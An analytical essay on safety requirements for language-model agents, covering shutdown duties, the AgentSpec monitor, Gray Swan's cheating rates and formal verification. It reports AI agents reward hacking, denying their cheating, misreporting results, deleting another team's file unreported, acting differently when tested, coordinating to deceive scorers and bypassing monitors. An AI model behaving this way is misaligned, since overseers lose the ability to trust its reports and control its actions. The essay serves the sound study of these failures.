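In rules that took about ten years to write, the main car-making countries have agreed on the kinds of evidence a manufacturer should produce and on a common list of duties. The common list makes it easier for one country to understand another's decision. National authorities still have to decide how much risk is unreasonable, what counts as causing a collision and which tests to run. Traffic law also remains national, or in the US mostly a matter for the states, so a car's behavior may be legal in one place and illegal in another.

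Some of the remaining gaps are in the text of Regulation 185. In September 2026, the UK gave the UN working group a list of inconsistencies in the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The list includes requirements with no provision for assessing them and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. The group has begun planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028, and the UK has asked it to agree definitions for remote assistance and to consider what a car should do when expected remote help does not arrive.

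## Software agents built on language models

In a software agent built on a language model, the model reads an instruction in ordinary language, chooses an action such as running a program or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again until the task ends. These agents have no fixed purpose, so the same agent might book a flight and later rewrite a company's billing software. By contrast, a regulator who assesses a driverless taxi knows what the taxi is for and roughly where it will drive.

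An agent acts through programs called tools. An agent that takes ten steps and has 20 tools to choose from at each one has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tool calls, not counting what it types into each tool. The requirements also change with every task, because the user writes new ones each time, and nobody reviews these instructions for gaps before the agent acts on them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but the agent might pick a new colleague with the same name.

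A self-driving car's operational design domain specifies conditions such as roads and weather. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is the list of accounts, files and network addresses it can reach. Software can enforce this list quite strictly, whereas a car may not detect that it has left its domain. But the list limits only what the agent can reach directly, so an agent that can only send email can still affect anyone who reads its messages.

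### Three duties from Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main requirements are that models accept shutdown, fail a task rather than work around the rules, and put human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

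A tester would need more detail to check these principles. The table shows what testable versions might look like, with invented numbers.

| Duty | Trigger | Observable action | Time limit | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | An authorised person sends the stop command | The agent starts nothing new, and every program it launched stops | 5 s | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fail a task before breaking a rule | The task cannot be finished within the listed rules | The agent reports the task as unfinished and has broken none of the rules | 30 min from the start | 1 in 1,000 |
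| Put human control above finishing | An authorised person withdraws a permission during the task | No later action uses that permission by any route | From the next action | 1 in 10,000 |

Stopping within five seconds is not always safe. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases could leave half of them in each. Developers have to define the state in which the agent should stop, as they do with a car's minimal risk condition, and perhaps allow it 30 seconds to undo its current step. A separate program should cut off the agent's access when the time runs out. The model itself would only be required not to interfere with that program, which is a narrower requirement and easier to test.

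To test the second duty, testers need tasks known to be impossible within the rules, such as making a program pass a faulty test without editing the test. An agent that gave up on every task would comply, so the requirement also needs to limit how often an agent may abandon feasible tasks. The evidence has to come from logs of what the agent did rather than from its own account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

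The phrase "by any route" makes the third duty difficult. For example, an agent that has lost access to a customer database might read last night's backup instead. The company can revoke access only to the copies it knows about, and it cannot take back data the agent has already read.

Software agents can be tested much faster than cars. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails a duty less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes a minute, a hundred copies of the agent could finish them in five hours, although trials that repeat the same few situations would provide much weaker evidence. The permitted failure rate also has to reflect how widely people use the agent. If a service handles a million tasks a day and one in a hundred cannot be completed without breaking a rule, an agent that breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 such tasks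 will still do so ten times a day.

### Rules that a program can check

One way to enforce such duties is to place a runtime monitor between the model's decision and the action. AgentSpec is a small language for writing the monitor's rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. For the transfer to Bob, Wang and colleagues write:

*trigger* Transfer; *check* !is_to_family_member; *enforce* user_inspection

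The exclamation mark means "not". Whenever the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the family, the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also have the monitor stop the agent, run a preset action, or send the model a message that it has broken a rule and must produce another plan.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, apparently leaving out two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. The share is 91% without those two. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one in six flags was unnecessary.

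In another test, an agent that controls a robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. The rules reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios in which a simulated car had broken traffic laws or become stuck, every run complied once the rules were in place. The checks took milliseconds.

These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results show that the language can express such rules and that the monitor enforces them, but not that a developer would have thought of the rules in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, now an old model, caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

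Much of the difficulty lies in the rules' conditions. Checking whether someone is a "family member" requires a correct list of relatives, and a rule against pouring water on the wrong things requires a list of objects that may get wet. Triggers can also fail. If the agent can run its own programs, it might write one that contacts the bank directly, which would not trigger a rule tied to the transfer tool. The rules therefore work best when that tool is the agent's only way to reach the bank.

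### Harms that action rules cannot express

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The command to delete a file is the same whether or not anyone needs the file. A rule could require confirmation for every deletion in a shared folder, but a user who sees dozens of these requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

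An agent can also cause harm through what it writes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes cases in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 misreported its own work, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. Writing a summary is a permitted action, so a monitor could catch the error only by comparing the summary with the code. If the agent gives medical or legal advice, the monitor may have nothing to compare it with.

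Reports from users suggest that such cases are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Nobody has verified the incidents. A language model sorted the complaints, labelling 17% as destructive actions, which rules could often catch, and 43% as overeagerness, meaning roughly that the agent did more than the user wanted. Whether an agent has done too much depends on what the user intended, which the agent's log may not contain. Action rules seem most useful for a short list of serious, easily recognised actions, such as moving money or deleting backups.

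### Gray Swan's cheating rate

A requirement can also limit how often an agent misbehaves, without listing the forbidden actions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is usually called reward hacking. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

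| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A company choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash for unsupervised work has learned something useful. The smaller differences are less certain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that means 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated once and Claude Fable 5.2 about five times. Two models with the same underlying rate would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. (The published rates don't all fit exactly 125 runs, so some scenarios probably had more or fewer.)

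If a buyer required agents to cheat in fewer than 1% of runs, even the best model in the table would not have been shown to comply. It cheated in one of 125 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. Showing compliance would take about 300 independent runs without any cheating, and more if scenarios were repeated five times each, because those repeats are not fully independent.

The rate also applies only to these scenarios, which are not a random sample of the work people give to agents. On another benchmark, which peralice helped to run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check what the graders counted as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that a language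 model acting as judge detects cheating very well in unambiguous cases, but this finding doesn't extend to ambiguous ones.

The chess experiment in Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) shows how much a model's behavior can depend on an ambiguous rule. OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 games when the instructions said they were testing "your ability to play chess", but in one game out of ten when Hoang replaced "ability" with "own reasoning". Hoang suggests that the model may have misread the first version rather than knowingly broken a rule. Brendan Long, replying to the post, points out that a user needs to know the right wording before giving the instruction. Both points seem right, but Hoang's concerns whether the model is to blame, while a safety requirement has to cover the instructions that people actually write.

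Clearer instructions reduce cheating, but not enough to rely on them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

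Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. peralice reports that adding a line describing one environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but if the effect is general, recognisable tests will understate how often models cheat in ordinary use. Anthropic's audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company has given little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

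The rate at which a single agent cheats is also a poor guide to how a team will behave. If 100 agents each cheat independently in 0.8% of tasks, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them cheats when each does one task. The others may then copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A requirement for teams therefore needs its own tests, including some in which one agent has already cheated.

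### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Tests rest on assumptions about the test environment, which can be wrong. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions.

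The test relied on the assumption that every system the agent could reach was part of the simulation. If that had been true, the agent's actions could have harmed nobody outside. The instructions stated it as a fact, and evidently no check stopped the tests when it was false. A requirement on the test environment could be:

*Before each run and every minute during it, a program outside the agent's control shall check that no connection to an outside network is possible. If one is, the program shall disconnect the agent within five seconds.*

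Engineers can test limits on an agent's network access by trying to open a connection that should be blocked. Trying only a few known websites could miss other routes, so the network should also block all addresses except those on an approved list.

The agent also needs a requirement, because the check may fail. It could be required to stop and alert a person when it finds evidence that a system is real. But a good simulation contains much of the same evidence, so an agent that obeyed strictly would keep stopping in tests that were working properly. In its published principles, Anthropic more broadly asks Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. An agent that did this would not rely on the assumption that it is in a test, but the models in these incidents did not do this.

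OpenAI had a different isolation failure in July. Faisal describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. This also undermines the statistics, because runs that share information are not independent trials. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using both companies' models had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Testers at several organisations had evidently relied on boundaries that failed.

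### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would replace most of this testing with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a family of methods with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. With *W* for the world model, *φ* for the specification and *δ* for the permitted risk, the verifier has to show that

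P(*φ* holds, according to *W*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

For the agent that cleans up shared storage, the world model could record which jobs use which files. The specification would require that no job lose a file it needs, and the verifier would check each planned deletion before the agent acts. This specification is stronger than a rule about the delete command because it concerns the effect on jobs. It also seems feasible, since the storage system is software and its records could be complete.

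The main objection to formal verification is that most of the world is hard to model precisely. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, and that its value depends on how well those symbols match physical reality. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a precise enough model of the human body or enough data about its current state. Similarly, verifying an agent that sends emails would require a model that predicts how people respond to them. Harm is also hard to specify, because a message that loses a company a customer may be harmful or may be an honest answer about a faulty product.

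Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities, including some to which nobody can assign a probability, and the guarantee can be a limit on risk rather than a promise that nothing will go wrong. The specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not capture everything people value, and developers can start with narrow uses. During operation, a monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch the system to a safe mode if the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help build the models and find the proofs.

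These replies work well for narrow uses but are less convincing for a general-purpose agent. A model broad enough to cover every way people might respond to an email would include harmful responses, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every message. Monitoring helps only if the divergence appears before the harm is done. The verifier is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024, because AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, but a proof cannot establish that the world model it assumes is accurate.

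An error in the world model can create far more risk than the proof allows for. If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%. Anthropic's tests illustrate this kind of error. A verifier using a world model with no internet connection could have correctly proved that the agents would never affect an outside system.
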